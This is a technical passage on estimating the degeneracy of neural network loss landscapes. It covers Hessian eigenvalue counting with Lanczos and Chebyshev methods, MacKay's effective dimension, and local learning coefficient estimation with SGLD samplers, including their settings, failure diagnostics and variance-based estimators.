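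A few large eigenvalues are easy to find. In the image classifier of *Hessian Surgery* (2026), the largest eigenvalue is about 62,000 times the typical size of the rest, and ten Lanczos steps recovered all nine outliers. Estimating the full density took 90 steps and 10 probes. Even then, a few hundred values of θ have to represent every eigenvalue of the network, and most of those eigenvalues lie close to zero. The density is therefore least detailed near zero, where detail matters most for counting flat directions.

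Rounding errors can also make the algorithm find the same eigenvalue repeatedly. These copies, which Granziol and Juarev call ghosts, inflate any count that treats each θ as a separate eigenvalue. The remedy is to make each new Lanczos vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones, as Podorozhny does over 96 steps.

### Counting with a polynomial

*Fast methods for estimating the Numerical rank of large matrices* (Ubaru and Saad, 2016) presents another way to count eigenvalues, which Wang and colleagues later applied to a transformer. The method starts with a step function that is 1 above ε and 0 below. If one could apply this function to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, the trace of the resulting matrix would be the number of eigenvalues above ε.

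Computing a step function of a huge matrix is impractical, but for a polynomial p, we can compute p(H)v by repeatedly multiplying by H. The eigenvalues of p(H) are p(h) for each eigenvalue h of H, so if p is close to the step function, the trace of p(H) is close to the count. Hutchinson's estimator approximates this trace from the products p(H)v.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a range from a to b that contains all the eigenvalues. Shift and rescale the Hessian to B = (H − cI)/w, where c is the middle of the range and w half its width. The eigenvalues of B lie between −1 and 1, and the threshold becomes ε′ = (ε − c)/w.
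2. Write the step function as a sum of Chebyshev polynomials T₀, T₁, …, Tₘ with coefficients γ₀ = arccos(ε′)/π and γₖ = 2 sin(k arccos ε′)/(πk).
3. For each probe v, compute the vectors Tₖ(B)v from T₀(B)v = v, T₁(B)v = Bv and Tₖ₊₁(B)v = 2B Tₖ(B)v − Tₖ₋₁(B)v. Each new vector takes one Hessian-vector product.
4. Add up γₖ vᵀTₖ(B)v over k, and average over the probes.

Ubaru and Saad tested the method on a graph matrix with 5,981 rows and 4,030 eigenvalues above 0.169. With degree 96 and 30 probes, they estimated the count at 4,030.57. They report that a degree of about 50 and about 30 probes are usually enough. However, they assume that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues and that a clear gap separates the relevant eigenvalues from the noise.

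Singh and colleagues conclude that such iterative methods cannot usefully approximate neural network Hessians, because the spectra lack this gap. This conclusion is too strong if the aim is to count eigenvalues above a stated threshold, since that count exists for any spectrum. But the polynomial's errors matter much more without a gap.

Chebyshev polynomials grow very quickly outside the range −1 to 1. At 1.01, T₁₀₀ is about 685,000, so a single eigenvalue just outside the range can ruin the estimate, but setting the range too wide blurs the step.

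**Degree.** The polynomial rises from 0 to 1 over a width of roughly πw/m. In one setting, Wang and colleagues used a range from −1,000 to 6,000, a threshold of 500 and degree 100. The rise is then about 100 wide, so the count cannot distinguish an eigenvalue of 480 from one of 520. Resolving a threshold of 1 within the same range would take a degree of roughly 8,000, and as many Hessian-vector products for each probe.

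The polynomial also ripples on both sides of the step, and this can be worse than the blur. With the settings just given, the plain Chebyshev sum equals about 0.017 at h = 0, where it should be 0. In a model with 3 million parameters and nearly all eigenvalues close to zero, these errors add about 50,000 to the count. Ubaru and colleagues recommend damping, which multiplies each coefficient by a factor that shrinks as k grows. This suppresses the ripples but widens the step. A simple test is to evaluate the finished polynomial at zero and multiply by d. If the product is not much smaller than the estimated rank, the estimate is mostly error.

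**Probes.** For an ideal step function and a count of r, an estimate from one probe has a standard deviation of at most √(2r). This bound is 2 percent of the count when r = 5,000 but over 30 percent when r = 20. Wang and colleagues used one probe, which is therefore adequate for a large count but poor for a small one.

**Data samples.** Wang and colleagues used three samples for the rank. With few samples, the Hessian can differ a lot from that of the population loss. In *Hessian Surgery*, the directions of the nine largest eigenvalues differed from those computed with 512 images by an average of 24 degrees when computed with 128 images, and 14 degrees with 256. *WinQ* (2026) uses 200,000 training tokens to estimate the spectrum of a language model. Having few samples also limits the rank of the output-response part to the number of predictions times the number of outputs, so three images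 and ten classes allow a rank of at most 30 for any network. Using the same data and probes at every checkpoint helps avoid mistaking a change in the sample for a change in the network.

### Choosing the threshold

Ubaru and Saad look for a valley in the eigenvalue density and place the threshold there. A low-rank matrix with a little noise has a tall peak near zero, then a gap, then the relevant eigenvalues, so any threshold in the gap gives the same count. Ubaru and colleagues also describe matrices that have no gap because noise hides the small relevant eigenvalues. For these, there is no clear way to recover the original rank.

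Neural networks tend to have no clear gap between near-zero and larger Hessian eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues often found none and set their threshold arbitrarily. One reason is that the loss is an average over data. A parameter that matters for only one token in 10,000 contributes about a ten-thousandth of the curvature it would if it mattered equally for every token, and language contains patterns with a wide range of frequencies. Directions in which the loss grows as a higher power, such as w₂⁴, also add small eigenvalues. The second derivative of w₂⁴ is 12w₂², which is zero at the minimum but 0.12 at w₂ = 0.1, so a checkpoint slightly off the minimum has a small positive eigenvalue instead of a zero.

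Suppose the Hessian of a six-parameter model has eigenvalues 40, 4, 0.4, 0.04, 0.004 and 0. Its exact rank is 5, but its approximate rank is 2 for a threshold of 1, 3 for 0.1, 4 for 0.01 and 5 for 0.001. If the eigenvalues were instead 40, 4, 0.4 and three zeros, every threshold from 0.001 to 0.1 would give an approximate rank of 3.

Over a training run, one must also decide whether the threshold should stay fixed or move with the spectrum. Podorozhny argues for a multiple of the largest eigenvalue, since multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies every eigenvalue by the same constant without changing the geometry. But a moving threshold creates its own false changes, as three invented checkpoints show:

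| Checkpoint | Eigenvalues | Number above 0.1 | Number above 0.005 × largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 4, 0.4, 0.04, 0.004, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B: only the largest grows | 400, 4, 0.4, 0.04, 0.004, 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C: all grow tenfold | 400, 40, 4, 0.4, 0.04, 0 | 4 | 3 |

From A to B, the rank counted with the relative threshold falls by one, although no direction has become flatter. The rank counted with the fixed threshold rises by one from A to C, although the landscape has only become steeper overall.

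Wang and colleagues tried both a fixed and an adaptive threshold. The fixed threshold was 500, with a range wide enough for the largest eigenvalue of the whole run, about 5,000. The adaptive threshold was 0.07 times the largest eigenvalue at each checkpoint, with a range of 1.2 times that eigenvalue on either side of zero. Both thresholds are so high that they count only the steepest directions and miss many others that are not flat. The ripple problem is also worse in the adaptive version, where the plain degree-100 polynomial is about 0.045 at zero. These errors may partly explain why their results were inconclusive.

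They suggest several improvements, including smoothing the largest eigenvalue over time and holding the threshold fixed during each period when the spectrum changes little. A more principled option is to choose ε based on how much dropping all the eigenvalues below it would change the loss. Reporting the count at several thresholds takes little extra computation, because the Lanczos weights or Chebyshev vectors from one computation can be reused for all of them. A stage boundary that appears at only one threshold is not very reliable.

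### Negative eigenvalues and rescaled weights

Away from a minimum, some eigenvalues are negative. A step function at ε ignores them, but the singular value decomposition that Singh and colleagues used counts them because it returns their absolute values.

Counting only positive eigenvalues can give a very different result from counting all nonzero ones. In the 10-8-10 linear network, the number of nonzero eigenvalues rises only from 48 to 51 between the zero-weight saddle and the most degenerate rank-3 solution. The number of positive eigenvalues rises from 24 to 51, because half of the 48 at the saddle are negative.

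It is best to report the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues separately. Podorozhny counts an eigenvalue as negative only if it is below −0.001 times the largest eigenvalue, so that noise around zero is not counted. Another option is to use only the output-response part of the Hessian, which has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses but leaves out the curvature that comes from the remaining errors.

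Rescaling weights can change the approximate rank even at an exact minimum. For example, a network with one input, one hidden unit and the output abx might have the loss (ab − 1)². At any minimum, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and 2(a² + b²). The second is 4 when a = b = 1, and about 200 when a = 10 and b = 0.1. The network computes the same function and the exact rank is 1 in both cases, but with a threshold of 10 the approximate rank is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

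In Podorozhny's simplest case, a diagonal Hessian, rescaling the parameters can make all the eigenvalues equal to 1. If the eigenvalues were 100 and 0.01, this would raise the number above a threshold of 0.1 from one to two. Training constantly changes the scale of weights. When a normalization layer makes the output independent of the scale of the weights before it, doubling those weights divides their part of the Hessian by four. The approximate rank can therefore change while the network's function stays the same.

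### MacKay's effective dimension

A hard threshold counts an eigenvalue just above ε as 1 and one just below it as 0. The physicist David MacKay's effective dimension replaces the jump with a smooth rise:

effective dimension = sum of h/(h + ε) over all eigenvalues h.

An eigenvalue much larger than ε contributes nearly 1, one equal to ε contributes 1/2, and a zero eigenvalue contributes 0. For the six eigenvalues of checkpoint A, the sum is 2.10 for ε = 1, 3.10 for ε = 0.1, 4.06 for ε = 0.01 and 4.77 for ε = 0.001. As ε goes to zero, the sum approaches the exact rank.

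The soft count still depends on ε, but a small shift in one eigenvalue can no longer change it by a whole unit. It is also easier to estimate, because a polynomial can approximate a smooth function far better than a jump. The Lanczos weights give the sum directly if one replaces "θ above ε" with θ/(θ + ε). The formula requires nonnegative eigenvalues, since with ε = 0.1, an eigenvalue of −0.099 would contribute −99 to the count.

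If the loss is exactly quadratic, the expected LLC estimate is half of this sum, with ε equal to γ/(nβ), the sampler's localization strength divided by its effective sample size. In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) compared the half-sum with LLC estimates for the feed-forward block of small transformers trained with seven optimizers. Shirodkar computed the half-sum from an approximation to the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to its parameters. The half-sum's rank correlation with the LLC estimates was 0.82, compared with 0.29 for the matrix rank alone. Seven optimizers are a small sample, but the result suggests that counting eigenvalues without considering their size misses much of what the LLC estimate captures.

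### Measuring how flat a direction is

At an exact minimum, these counts don't distinguish a direction in which the loss grows quartically from one in which it is constant, since both have a zero eigenvalue. Shirodkar proposes distinguishing them at a single checkpoint by moving a small distance along a flat direction and measuring how quickly the Fisher information grows.

Suppose, as in Kurumadani's models, that moving a distance t along the direction changes the network's output in proportion to tᵏ and the loss in proportion to t²ᵏ. The rate of change of the output is proportional to tᵏ⁻¹, and the Fisher information along the direction is proportional to its square:

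Fisher information ∝ t^(2(k−1)).

On a plot with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line of slope 2(k − 1), so the slope gives the *order* k. An ordinary curved direction has slope 0 and k = 1. In a quartic direction, doubling t multiplies the Fisher information by 4, so the slope is 2 and k = 2. On its own, a direction of order k contributes 1/(2k) to λ.

If the direction is an exact symmetry, the Fisher information stays near zero no matter how far you move. But some symmetries follow curved paths, and moving in a straight line departs slightly from the path, which also produces a slope of 2. Shirodkar distinguishes these cases by the size of the Fisher information. In a vision transformer, rotating the query and key weights of an attention head together leaves its output unchanged, and the Fisher information along this symmetry was about a million times smaller than along an ordinary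 direction.

Shirodkar chooses the direction to test with a *detector*, which searches each layer for unused combinations of inputs or output gradients and assembles them into one direction. The smallest eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix are unsuitable because they mostly reflect exact symmetries rather than the directions of interest. The program then measures the Fisher information at 16 distances along the chosen direction and accepts an order only if a straight line fits well.

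Most of the tests use a hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. Growing both sets of weights in proportion to t changes the output as t² if the activation function is GELU, t³ if it is the square of ReLU and t⁴ if it is the cube. On constructed networks, the method returned exponents of 2, 3 and 4. For trained deep linear networks with three, four and five layers, where the exponent should equal the depth, it returned 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07. In vision transformers trained on 100 ImageNet classes, it returned 3.00 for squared ReLU and about 2.02 for GELU. The result depends on the detector used. On a GELU transformer, a scan along a single coordinate gave 1.29 instead of 2.

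Shirodkar also ran an LLC sampler on a small transformer trained on modular addition. The estimate was 116.7 ± 2.2 and took 453 seconds, including a search over 25 combinations of settings. Measuring the order of one direction took 18 seconds and gave k = 3, a contribution of 1/6. The times are for different tasks, since the sampler's estimate covers the whole model. With settings carried over without retuning, the sampler gave 157 ± 57 on a GELU network and failed its convergence check. The two LLC estimates are for different networks and so measure different quantities, but the wide error in the second illustrates the need for tuning.

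The contributions 1/(2k) do not simply add up to λ. For example, the loss w₁²w₂² grows as t⁴ along the diagonal, so the method would give k = 2 and a contribution of 1/4, but the true λ is 1/2. Shirodkar therefore has to work out how the flat directions intersect. This gave the correct λ in twelve models whose intersections can all be listed. The automatic procedure failed for linear networks with wide layers, which needed separate rules.

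A more basic limitation of the method as a stage marker is that it works only if a flat direction has already formed and the checkpoint lies at the degenerate point along it. Shirodkar expects ordinary language-model pretraining to be mostly in a phase where the network is still adding structure, and the method returns no order in that phase. In one run on modular addition, the method did track a change through the number of flat directions in one block, which rose from 188 to 562 over four checkpoints while their order stayed near 3.

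Each kind of layer also needs its own detector, and the method misses any flat direction that no detector finds. Detectors exist for unused attention heads and unused experts in mixture-of-experts models, but Shirodkar found no clean example of either to test them on. The evidence so far comes from one single-author preprint, which builds on the author's earlier preprints.

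## How to estimate the local learning coefficient

A Hessian count uses the curvature at a single point. An LLC estimate comes instead from moving the parameters at random around the checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The standard estimator, which Lau and colleagues introduced, is

λ̂ = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at the checkpoint).

The effective sample size nβ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

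A short calculation shows why this returns λ. Suppose the volume of parameters with a loss within K of the minimum is cK^λ. Differentiating with respect to K shows that the density of parameters at excess loss K is proportional to K^(λ−1). If the sampler visits each parameter setting with probability proportional to e^(−nβK), the density of samples at excess loss K is proportional to K^(λ−1) e^(−nβK). The average of K is then λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. For example, in the basin w₁² + w₂², where λ = 1, sampling with nβ = 30 gives an average loss 1/30 above the minimum.

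The volume law holds only for small K, so nβ should be large. But the sampler uses the loss on n samples, not the population loss, so if β is too large, the estimate reflects noise in those samples. Watanabe proved that at a local minimum the estimate is unbiased in the limit of large n if β shrinks in proportion to 1/log n. Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, which makes nβ about 72,400 for a million samples.

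### The sampler

The samples must stay near the checkpoint w*, so Lau and colleagues add a pull towards it. The sampler's target is the localized distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²),

where γ is the localization strength. If the loss is flat in some direction, the samples spread about 1/√γ to either side of the checkpoint.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws from this distribution approximately. It is gradient descent on small batches of data, with random noise added at each step. With step size η, batch size m and T steps, the procedure is:

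1. Compute the loss at the checkpoint, L(w*), on a large sample, and set w = w*.
2. Draw a batch of m samples. Compute its loss and gradient g at w, and record the loss.
3. Replace w by w − (η/2)[nβ g + γ(w − w*)] + √η z, where z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T recorded losses. Discard the early ones, from before the loss levelled off (the *burn-in*).
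5. Average the remaining losses, subtract L(w*) and multiply by nβ.
6. Run several such chains with different random numbers and average their estimates.

Each step takes about as much compute as a training step, because the same pass through the network gives both the loss and the gradient. The loss at the checkpoint needs to be measured more carefully, since any error in it is multiplied by nβ. An error of 0.01 shifts the estimate by 0.2 if nβ is 21.7, but by 724 if nβ is 72,400.

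### The threshold in a quadratic basin

If the basin is exactly quadratic, we can work out what a perfect sampler would return. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h, the loss rises by ½hx² at distance x. The localized distribution in that direction is proportional to exp(−½(nβh + γ)x²), a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβh + γ). The average rise in loss is therefore ½h/(nβh + γ). Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

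expected λ̂ = ½ × sum of nβh/(nβh + γ).

Dividing the numerator and denominator of each fraction by nβ gives h/(h + γ/nβ), so the sum is MacKay's effective dimension with threshold γ/nβ. An LLC estimate therefore also has a curvature threshold, though an implicit one.

In an example with three directions whose eigenvalues are 100, 1 and 0.01, and with nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the threshold is 200/30, or about 6.7.

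| Eigenvalue h | nβh/(nβh + γ) | Contribution to λ̂ | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.938 | 0.469 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.130 | 0.065 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 0.0007 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 0.53 | 1.5 |

The estimate is about a third of the true value, and running more or longer chains would not change that. It also now depends on curvature. If training made every direction ten times steeper, λ would stay at 1.5 but the estimate would rise to about 0.80.

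As γ/nβ approaches zero, the estimate approaches half the Hessian rank, which is the correct λ for a quadratic basin. If localization is so strong that γ/nβ is much larger than every eigenvalue, the estimate is close to nβ/(2γ) times the Hessian trace, so it effectively measures the trace. Lau and colleagues note that an older flatness measure, the average rise in loss under Gaussian noise, is also approximately proportional to the trace.

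Localization also weakens the LLC's main theoretical advantage over the rank, its sensitivity to higher-order degeneracy. A direction in which the loss is w⁴ should contribute 1/4 to the LLC. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, localization keeps w so close to zero that the contribution is only about 0.002, almost the same as for a direction in which the loss is constant. With nβ = 72,400 and γ = 1, the contribution is 0.25 to two decimal places.

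### Limits on the step size

The same basin shows how large the steps can be. Each SGLD step multiplies the displacement x by 1 − (η/2)(nβh + γ) and adds noise. If this factor is below −1, every step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so stability requires

(η/2)(nβh + γ) < 2

in every direction. The steepest direction sets the limit.

Steps below the maximum size still spread the samples too widely. With a = nβh + γ, the variance v settles where v = (1 − ηa/2)²v + η, which gives v = 1/(a(1 − ηa/4)) instead of 1/a. The direction's contribution to λ̂ is therefore too large by a factor of 1/(1 − ηa/4), which is 2 at half the maximum step and about 1.05 at a twentieth of it.

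In the three-direction example, the steepest direction has a = 3,200, so the limit is η = 0.00125.

| Step size η | Expected λ̂ |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.54 |
| 0.0001 | 0.58 |
| 0.001 | 2.41 |
| 0.00125 or more | diverges |

At a step size of about 0.00084, the estimate would be exactly 1.5, the true λ, because the errors from localization and from the step size cancel. Getting the right value at one step size is therefore weak evidence that a sampler works. Getting nearly the same value across a range of step sizes is better evidence.

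Steps can also be too small. The samples start at the checkpoint and need about 1/(η(nβh + γ)) steps to spread out in a direction with eigenvalue h, or at most about 1/(ηγ). If the chain is too short, the samples have not fully spread out in the shallow directions, and the estimate is too low. Combined with the stability limit, this means that the slowest directions need at least about (1 + h_max/threshold)/4 steps, where h_max is the largest eigenvalue. Lowering the threshold tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many steps, much as a sharper polynomial filter takes more Hessian-vector products.

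### Choosing the settings

**Effective sample size.** The default, nβ = n/log n, causes problems on large datasets because a higher nβ forces smaller steps, and the random error of the batch gradients then grows relative to the noise that SGLD adds on purpose. In the quadratic basin, the ratio of the two variances is proportional to nβ/m, where m is the batch size. Hoogland and colleagues therefore recommend nβ = m/log m. For their language models, with m = 100, this gives 21.7. For their other transformer, which learns linear regression from examples in its input, m is 1,024 and the rule would give 148, but they used 66.7.

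**Localization strength.** Hoogland and colleagues advise making γ as small as possible without letting chains escape to better optima nearby. Lau and colleagues suggest 1 to 10, based mostly on linear networks. The published transformer settings are mostly higher:

| Model | nβ | γ | Step size | Chains × steps | Threshold γ/nβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer language model | 21.7 | 300 | 0.003 | 20 × 200 | 13.8 |
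| Two-layer language model | 21.7 | 100 | 0.001 | 20 × 200 | 4.6 |
| Regression transformer | 66.7 | 13.3 | 0.0003 | 10 × 5,000 | 0.2 |

The thresholds in the last column assume the SGLD update given above. Hoogland and colleagues print an update with γ/2 where Lau and colleagues have γ. If their code also uses γ/2, the true thresholds are half as large. Their printed update also has the wrong sign on the gradient, so following it literally would increase the loss. Reproducing a published estimate requires knowing the code's convention as well as the value of γ.

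A direction in which the loss is w⁴ would contribute about 0.006 to the estimate with the two-layer settings and about 0.15 with the regression settings. The regression estimates are therefore much better able to detect higher-order degeneracy.

These settings also take the sampler far from the low-loss limit. At nβ = 21.7, an estimate of 100, which is typical of the two-layer model's curve, means that the sampled loss averages 4.6 above the checkpoint's. For comparison, guessing uniformly among the 5,000 tokens in that model's vocabulary gives a loss of only 8.5. Such an estimate describes how the network responds to substantial damage and may not be close to the exponent for infinitesimal changes.

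**Step size.** Power iteration on the Hessian gives the largest eigenvalue, which the stability formula converts into a starting value for the step size. Wang and colleagues allowed for eigenvalues of up to about 5,000 in a transformer. With an eigenvalue of 5,000, nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, the limit would be about 0.00004. The chain may not diverge with larger steps, since a real loss stops being quadratic at some distance, but the formulas for the bias no longer apply.

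Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting and recommend a check from an older sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA accepts or rejects each proposed step in a way that corrects the error from finite step sizes. One can compute the acceptance probability at, say, every twentieth SGLD step without rejecting anything, and aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. A lower average calls for smaller steps and a higher one leaves room for larger steps. (The paper's text has these two instructions the wrong way round.)

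The three settings interact, so the next step is to try many combinations. Hoogland and colleagues did this for the regression transformer at training step 27,072, combining four, six and six values of the settings. The estimate should barely change when the step size changes by a factor of three, but it will usually change with γ, because changing γ moves the threshold. The estimate would plateau as γ varies only if the Hessian's spectrum had a gap, and such gaps are rare in neural networks. It is therefore worth computing the whole training curve for two or three values of γ to see whether its shape depends on the choice.

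Settings that work at the end of training can diverge earlier, so Hoogland and colleagues also checked theirs at some earlier checkpoints. The settings have to stay fixed for the whole run, because changing γ between checkpoints would move the threshold and could create a false stage boundary.

For the regression transformer, increasing the dataset beyond a certain size made little difference to the estimates, and the batch size had a negligible effect. Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed at every checkpoint so that each estimate uses the same batches and noise. This smooths the curve of estimates over training without changing its overall shape, but it can hide the sampling error. Repeating the estimates at some checkpoints with other seeds gives a measure of that error. In the regression transformer, the standard deviation between seeds averaged 4.2 over training, while the estimates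 rose above 100.

### Reading the traces

The main diagnostic is a plot of the running estimate against the number of sampling steps, with one line for each chain. The running estimate is nβ times the difference between the chain's average loss so far and the checkpoint's loss. When sampling works well, the lines rise from near zero, level off and end close together.

| Failure | What the plot shows | Usual cause | First remedy |
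|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Spikes, explosive growth or invalid numbers | Steps too large | Smaller steps |
| Unconverged chains | Lines still rising at the end | Steps too small or too few | More steps |
| Escape | One or more lines turn downwards, with losses below the checkpoint's | γ too small | Larger γ |
| Negative estimate | Average below zero | Escape, or a checkpoint on a slope | Larger γ |
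| Excessive localization | Lines level off quickly at a low value | γ too large | Smaller γ |

Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward drift in the loss can mean that the coefficient is seriously underestimated. The drift is easier to see in the raw loss than in the running estimate, which includes the low early values unless one discards the burn-in.

If only some chains escape, the problem is easy to miss because the average over chains may look reasonable. Smaller steps or shorter chains also prevent escape, but only because the chains explore less. When chains diverge or escape, Lau and colleagues prefer to keep γ between 1 and 10, reduce the step size gradually and lengthen the chains to compensate.

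Excessive localization is the hardest failure to detect because the chains converge quickly and agree. One test is to double γ. If the estimate falls by almost half, the sampler is measuring something close to the Hessian trace.

### Accuracy where λ is known

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on randomly generated deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which a formula gives the learning coefficient. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across several orders of magnitude, both at exact solutions and at the approximate minima reached after 50,000 training steps.

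The comparison is flawed because the tested solutions were random and could have a higher λ than the formula's minimum. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland fixed this by constructing solutions whose own λ they could calculate. They tested the most degenerate solutions in networks with up to about 100 million parameters, but stopped at about 10,000 parameters for less degenerate ones, because calculating their λ takes too long in larger networks. Each chain ran for 50,000 steps, and only the last tenth was used to estimate λ.

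SGLD's error depended too much on the step size to summarize in one number. In the 10-million-parameter networks, its average error was zero at some step size, but many chains diverged at that setting. In the small networks, SGLD was accurate at the less degenerate solutions, but its estimates were too low and more scattered at the most degenerate ones. Larger steps did not help much and made more chains fail. This matters for finding stages because a bias that varies with degeneracy can distort the shape of a training curve as well as its height.

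The checks are less direct for nonlinear networks. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) compares SGLD with MALA on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The two samplers agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 samples, which suggests that using batches and skipping the accept-or-reject step had little effect on the estimates. The comparison does not show whether the estimates are accurate, because the true λ of that network is unknown.

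In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) checked LLC estimates against a separate measure, compressibility, in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. They measured how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. In models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, higher LLC estimates generally went with lower compressibility. When they compressed by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. This is good evidence that the estimates reflect a real property of large models, but a curvature measure might also correlate with compressibility.

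One difference between these tests and the use of the estimator on transformers is the threshold. Hitchcock and Hoogland used nβ = 72,400 and γ = 1, so their threshold was about 0.000014, compared with 4.6 for the two-layer language model. The curvatures of different networks are not directly comparable, but when the thresholds are this far apart, accuracy in one setting is little evidence of accuracy in the other.

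The other gap is that deep linear networks don't test some kinds of degeneracy, such as an isolated quartic direction. In these networks, λ is always half the local codimension, the number of independent conditions that zero-loss solutions near the point must satisfy. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that in general this is only an upper bound. For the loss w⁴, there is one condition, w = 0, so half the codimension is 1/2, but λ is 1/4. The exact algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues could supply tests of such cases for models with two parameters, and they propose using it to calibrate samplers.

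### Why the sampler works at all

No theorem guarantees that SGLD converges for these losses. The usual proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this fails for every linear network with two or more layers, because the loss is a polynomial of degree four or higher. Other results show that such samplers must diverge when the gradient grows faster than linearly.

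The loss w⁴ shows how local sampling can still succeed. Without noise and localization, an SGLD step changes w to w − 2η nβ w³. If w² exceeds 1/(η nβ), each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. For η = 0.001 and nβ = 30, this happens beyond a distance of about 5.8. With localization strength γ = 200, the samples typically stay within about 0.07 of the checkpoint, so a chain of practical length will almost never reach the unstable region.

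Checkpoints in the middle of training raise a further problem, since they usually lie on a slope. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the simplest case, a loss that is exactly linear with gradient g. The sampler drifts downhill until the pull towards the checkpoint balances the slope, and the estimate is

λ̂ = −(nβ)²|g|²/γ.

The estimate is negative when the loss has a slope but no curvature. With nβ = 21.7, a gradient of length 1 lowers the estimate by 4.7 if γ = 100 and by 471 if γ = 1. This helps explain why Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable curves once localization was strong enough, because the slope then makes little difference compared with estimates of around 100. But a small slope effect doesn't show that the rest of the estimate is an LLC. The case for using the estimator in mid-training is still empirical,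 and the strong localization that stabilizes it also raises the curvature a direction needs to count toward the estimate.

### Better samplers

Plain SGLD uses the same step size for every parameter, so the steepest directions limit the step size for all the others. RMSProp-SGLD (2016) divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its gradients and scales the noise to match. This makes the steps smaller for steep parameters than for flat ones. AdamSGLD also adapts to past gradients, as the Adam optimizer does.

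Hitchcock and Hoogland compared two adaptive samplers, RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD, with SGLD and two samplers that use momentum. In networks with a million or more parameters, the adaptive samplers gave accurate estimates over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. They were also better at ranking pairs of networks by λ, even at step sizes too small for accurate values, and correct ranking may be enough for a stage marker. Their advantage was less clear at 100,000 parameters. In networks with up to 10,000 parameters, the momentum samplers did best overall, and the adaptive samplers gave values that were consistently too high at the less degenerate solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this.

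They prefer RMSProp-SGLD to AdamSGLD because RMSProp-SGLD's failures are obvious. When the steps are too large, its estimates jump far above d/2, the largest possible λ for d parameters, and the loss shows large spikes. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, with no clear sign in the loss.

They also compared RMSProp-SGLD with plain SGLD on single attention heads of a four-layer transformer, using the weight-refined LLC. This is the LLC of one part of a network with all other parameters held at their checkpoint values, so the sampler runs on that part alone. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves over training, while plain SGLD did not and sometimes returned plausible but wrong values. The comparison could test only stability because λ is not known for the heads. Even so, RMSProp-SGLD is the better default for a large network.

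### Estimating from the variance

Another estimator, which Imai proposed in 2019, uses the variance of the sampled loss and doesn't need the checkpoint's loss, L(w*). If the excess loss K has a density proportional to K^(λ−1) e^(−nβK), its variance is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance of the sampled loss by (nβ)² gives λ. Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its variance, so an error in L(w*) doesn't affect the estimate.

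Batch noise matters much more, however. In an average, random errors in the batch losses tend to cancel, but in a variance they add up. Cai's remedy is to evaluate the loss at each sampled point on N fresh batches. The spread among those N values measures the noise, which one can then subtract:

λ̂ = (nβ)² × (variance of the N-batch averages − average within-point variance/N).

Cai proves that this gives an unbiased estimate of the noiseless variance over the points the sampler visited, even if the chain has not converged. The evaluation batches must be independent of those that drive the sampler.

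The correction changed the result for a small network trained on MNIST. At epoch 40, noise made up 77.5 percent of the uncorrected variance. From epoch 40 to epoch 100, the uncorrected estimate fell in all five training runs, while the corrected one reached a low point in mid-training and then rose. An uncorrected variance could therefore misplace a turning point or miss it. The corrected estimate fell early and rose late in 19 of 20 combinations of training run and localization strength. The true λ is unknown here, so the experiment shows that the corrected curve is reproducible but not that it is accurate.

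The variance estimate also has a threshold. In a quadratic basin, it equals half the sum of the squares of the same fractions, nβh/(nβh + γ). For the example with eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01, it is 0.45, slightly further from the true value of 1.5 than the standard estimate of 0.53.

On a linear slope, the variance estimate is +(nβ)²|g|²/γ, which is the standard estimate with its sign flipped. A steep slope therefore looks like high complexity, which is harder to recognize as an error than an impossible negative value. But one can compute both estimates from the same chain. In a quadratic basin, the variance estimate never exceeds the standard one, so if it is well above the standard estimate after the noise correction, the checkpoint is probably on a slope.

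## How to turn a curve over training into stage boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues divide the curve of LLC estimates across checkpoints into stages by putting a boundary at each *plateau*, a point where the curve briefly stops rising or falling. They do this because theory predicts that in Bayesian learning, λ stays constant for a while and then jumps.

### Why λ jumps in Bayesian learning

Bayesian learning starts with a *prior*, a weighting of all parameter settings before any data arrive. Each sample shifts weight towards the settings that predicted it well, and the resulting weighting is the *posterior*. The *free energy* of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of the region's weight before one rescales the total to 1, so a lower free energy means more posterior weight. For a region around a minimum with loss L and local learning coefficient λ, after n samples,

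free energy ≈ nL + λ log n.

This is Watanabe's free energy formula, without some smaller terms that depend on the prior and the multiplicity. It follows from the volume law. A parameter setting whose loss is K above the minimum has e^(−nK) times the weight of one at the minimum, so only settings within about 1/n of the minimum contribute much. Their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ, and the weight at the minimum is e^(−nL). The total weight is therefore roughly e^(−nL) (1/n)^λ, and its negative logarithm is nL + λ log n.

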